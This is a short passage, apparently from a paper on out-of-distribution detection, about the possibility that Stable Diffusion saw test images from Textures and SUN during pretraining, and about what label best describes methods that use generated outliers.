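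Many photographs in test sets such as Textures and SUN came from the web, so Stable Diffusion may have been trained on some of them. This probably has little effect on the scores, because the detector never trains on those photographs directly and a generator rarely reproduces a particular photograph. But the system as a whole may have had exposure to the test images that an ordinary classifier would not, so "no collected outliers" would be a more accurate label for these methods than "in-distribution data only".
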